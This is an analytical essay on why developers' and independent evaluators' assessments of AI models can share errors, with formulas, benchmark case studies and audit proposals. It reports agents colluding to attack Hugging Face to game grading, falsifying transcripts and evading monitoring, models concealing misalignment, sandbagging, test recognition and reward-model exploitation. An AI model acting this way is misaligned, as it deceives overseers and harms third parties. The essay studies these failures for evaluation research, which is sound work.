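### How large an error a small gap can hide

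Suppose that each side's error averages zero and has a standard deviation of s points. The correlation between the errors, r, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The variance of the difference between the errors is then s² + s² − 2rs², and the variance of their average is (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4. Taking square roots gives the typical sizes:

typical gap = s × √(2(1 − r))

typical error of the average = s × √((1 + r)/2)

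If s is 5 points and r is 0.9, the two scores typically differ by about 2.2 points, but their average is typically off by about 4.9, so averaging in the second evaluation removes almost none of the original error.

| Correlation r | Typical gap | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 0.9 | 2.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.99 | 0.7 points | 5.0 points |

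As the errors become more alike, the two sides agree more closely and their average becomes less accurate. But a gap can also be small because both errors are small. Two evaluators with unrelated errors of only 1.6 points each would also typically differ by 2.2 points, and their average would be off by 1.1. Someone who has only the two scores cannot tell whether the evaluators share a larger error or have small, unrelated ones.

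The choice of questions alone can produce a correlation of 0.9. Under the pattern that Wang found, question error is as large as the run error of a single run. If both sides run the same questions K times, the correlation between their errors is therefore K/(K + 1), which is 0.9 for nine runs. For a model at 85% on GPQA Diamond, s would then be about 1.9 points, much less than 5. Extra runs would bring the two sides' scores closer together, but both could still be too high or too low because of the choice of questions.

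Adding more evaluators of the same kind hardly reduces the error. If each evaluator has a typical error of s and the correlation between their errors is r, the average of n estimates has a typical error of s × √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n). With s at 5 points and r at 0.9, the average of ten estimates would still typically be off by 4.8 points, and adding more evaluators could not bring this below 4.7. If the errors were unrelated, the average of ten would typically be off by 1.6 points. Between-evaluator variation doesn't reveal the shared error, because it measures only how much evaluators differ.

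### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real problem reports from open-source projects. A model has to change a project's code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI had software developers screen the tasks in 2024, and for the next year and a half both AI developers and independent evaluators such as Epoch AI used the benchmark widely.

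In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, partly because many of the tests rejected correct work. OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description did not include. The other reason was contamination. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original programmers' solution, or other details, for some tasks.

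About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 84%. A score of 80% could come from a model that solved nearly all the other tasks, or from a weaker one that had memorized some of the answers. Memorization helps even with the faulty tasks, because a model trained on the original solution can reproduce the function name the tests require. An outsider who ran the same 500 tasks would have got about the same score as the developer and couldn't have told from it which explanation was right.

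ExploitGym, a newer public benchmark, has a similar problem. It contains 869 real software weaknesses, and the model has to turn each one into a working attack, but some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Grading could also introduce shared errors. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the model being tested also judged whether each of its own successes had used the intended weakness. The judging method had performed well on examples that experts had checked, but a model may be lenient towards its own work. An independent evaluator who used the same procedure would repeat any such leniency.

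### Models that recognise a test

New questions do not help if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. It told the model, in effect, that a high score might lead to the removal of some of its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment. The figure was 0% in the comparison samples, so the threat probably made the model suspect a test.

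The samples in which the model showed no sign of recognising a test are more informative. Even if every wrong answer came from them, the model got more than 99% of them right. That is evidence against sandbagging, provided that the model states its suspicions in its reasoning. If it sometimes recognised a test without saying so, the true share of samples in which it recognised one was higher than 52%.

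A simple formula shows when this matters. Suppose a model recognises a share w of the test scenarios and misbehaves at rate a in those and at rate u in the rest:

measured rate = w × a + (1 − w) × u

If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be lower than its true rate. A measured rate of 1% then means a true rate of 2.1% if the model recognises 52% of the scenarios, and 50% if it recognises 98%. Developers and independent evaluators often write similar artificial scenarios, so both could report 1% in either case.

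Anthropic has tried to measure test recognition from the model's internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic barely estimated whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In the formula, Anthropic has measured something like w but not the difference between a and u. METR (2026) had a related doubt about Opus 4.6 and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

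### Information and tools from the developer

Outside evaluators often depend on the developer for facts they could not gather themselves. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on general trends and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. For Mythos 5.2, METR combined the result of its model-training contest with another questionnaire and interview. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. In both cases METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

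METR was open about all this, and it could not have run 212 benchmarks itself in ten business days. But if Anthropic's scores were too low because of weak elicitation, METR's estimate would have been too low for the same reason.

One of METR's two questions about Opus 5.5 was whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development. Testing the model could not settle this, because the question is about events inside the company. Anthropic still cited the external testing as consistent with its own finding on the pace of development.

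Six weeks later, the METR team with deeper access reached a less reassuring conclusion: it thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold two months before the system card came out. The two exercises did not measure quite the same thing, but anyone who had treated the September agreement as strong confirmation would have been overconfident. In the spring, METR had also repeated Anthropic's miscount in the survey of sixteen employees.

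Reviewers who work from published evidence depend even more on the developer. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably cannot replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. It also criticises the evidence for relying too much on a few experts' subjective judgement, and suspects poor elicitation in one automated test. If those experts were wrong, the reviewers probably were too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise accepts Anthropic's decision about biological weapons for the next model, but doubts that the company's method would detect a dangerous model in advance.

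Developers also supply testing tools and advice, such as OpenAI's request that evaluators use Codex as a minimum. This help can correct real mistakes. For example, GPT-5.5 does better in OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness summarises old material, so an outside evaluator who left this feature out would underestimate the model. However, if an evaluator adopts the developer's setup and their results then agree, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator has fixed its own error or adopted the developer's. Evaluators can reduce this ambiguity by testing the model in their own harness first, then in the developer's, and publishing both results.

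The choice of tasks also matters. Two of the companies that Anthropic hired to attack Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards used the same tasks as in earlier system cards, while Gray Swan wrote its own. A third team using the old tasks would have provided less new information than Gray Swan did, because Anthropic could already have strengthened the safeguards against those tasks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

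In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure their hacking skill. The tests included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model. OpenAI had meant to keep each agent isolated from the others.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test would be marked, so that they could get credit without solving the tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were doing this.

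Earlier tests had given a partial warning. About two weeks before the attack, METR had reported that Sol cheated unusually often and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. Both sides therefore knew about this behaviour, but METR's report contained no warning that hundreds of agents might organise an attack on another company.

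METR had even found the evidence somewhat reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking, and it cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its own use of the models as one reason for confidence. The attack weakens that argument considerably, because OpenAI did not notice a large, coordinated operation in one of its own tests while it was happening. It does not refute the argument, since the agents were apparently trying to pass a test rather than gain power, and METR's report did not cover the internal model. METR had also cautioned that ordinary pre-release testing could not show whether models were merely getting better at evading monitoring.

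The attack suggests that OpenAI and METR shared a blind spot in their test design. METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained, and OpenAI's ExploitGym runs were supposed to isolate each agent. A test that treats every agent as working alone cannot measure what many agents do together, however accurately it scores each one. Even specialists had not expected the result, and one of the three outside investigators later published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

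It is harder to judge how much warning OpenAI had. The company described earlier incidents from training at a conference in August but excluded them from the outside investigation. The investigators also did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the company's response.

The investigation relied on records that OpenAI supplied, which created new ways for the investigators and OpenAI to make the same error. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the approximately 1,300 transcripts. Anyone who trusted a falsified passage, inside OpenAI or outside, would have been misled in the same way, although all the changes that the investigators found were small. The three investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

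The investigators corrected at least one misreading after seeing more data. They had taken a term on the message board to mean a phase of a project, and learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about how the datasets were built and run more experiments, and then to examine a more complete set of transcripts.

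### How to expose a shared error

New private tests are the obvious remedy for leaked answers. If a model scores much lower on new tasks of equal difficulty, that shows both sides' public scores were misleading. OpenAI also recommends checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it tries to solve it. But new tasks can be expensive. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of one hacking benchmark would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each and which the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing.

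A different method can be more useful than a better version of the same one, even if it is less precise. In the example with s at 5 and r at 0.9, the average of the two scores was off by about 4.9 points. If the outsider instead used a method whose errors were unrelated to the developer's, the average would be more accurate as long as the outsider's typical error stayed below 8.4 points. The typical gap between the two scores would also rise, from 2.2 points to as much as 9.8, so the more useful pair of evaluations would look less reliable. This assumes that the outsider's errors average zero. If a poor harness always lowers the score, independence will not cancel that bias.

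Use after release can reveal problems that every test missed, but only if someone notices them. If people would notice every incident and a million sessions pass with none reported, the rate is probably below 3 in a million, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing none would be under 5%. If people would notice only one incident in a thousand, the rate could be as high as 3 in a thousand.

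Researchers can also plant a flaw and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The model had learned to get high scores from reward models, the automated judges used in training, by exploiting their supposed quirks. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth team could only use the model through an API and did not find it.

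In a blind audit like this one, the organisers know the right answer, so they can check each team's findings against it. An ordinary comparison between evaluators shows only whether they agree. If all four teams had been limited to the API, they might all have missed the flaw and agreed with one another.

Blind audits also give a rough estimate of how often an audit finds a flaw that is present, which a developer and a reviewer may dispute after a clean result. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, so a precise estimate would need many more trials. The planted flaw may also have been unusually easy to find, because the researchers created it with specially written documents that remained in the training data. A flaw that arose by accident might not leave such evidence.

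### Deeper audits and what they cost

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system. Outside auditors would use deep, secure access to confidential information to check a company's safety and security claims, and would examine its practices as well as its models. The four proposed levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

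These audits could correct errors caused by relying on a developer's summaries. An auditor who had seen the individual survey answers at the start would have caught Anthropic's miscount. But the lower levels of audit offer less protection if the underlying records are false or incomplete. The highest level depends on methods that researchers have not finished developing. Auditors would also need new tests, because access to a company's files does not fix a faulty benchmark or stop a model from recognising an artificial scenario.

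The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection to judging an evaluation by how much access the evaluators had. Major AI companies have promised to let outsiders see their operations, but evaluators still have to turn what they see into useful results. METR's experience at Anthropic supports the objection, because its team had unusually deep access and still found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Access did change METR's conclusions, however, so the objection should not be used to justify giving evaluators less access.

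Who chooses the evidence may matter more than how much there is. If a company selects a thousand transcripts, the auditor may miss whatever the company overlooked. A random sample of a hundred could be more informative. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, for a full investigation of an incident, METR wants researchers to be able to run the models involved, recreate the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Ideally, they would also retrain models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Each of these steps would let outsiders produce evidence the company did not already have.

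METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* applies the same idea to routine assessments. It proposes studying a developer's internal incidents and considering whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. A separate part of the assessment would examine whether the company's agents could do serious harm undetected. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote on X that outside testing also has to start earlier, because a dangerous model could cause harm during training or internal tests. The attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for this, though earlier testing would mean examining more versions of each model, including some that are never released.

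Independence takes money as well as staff time. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and few nonprofits could afford that much themselves. An evaluator that refused all help from the developer would also lose useful technical knowledge, and might test the model badly.

Voluntary access also depends on the company's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions, but admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, but auditors would still rely partly on the developer's staff to explain unfamiliar records.
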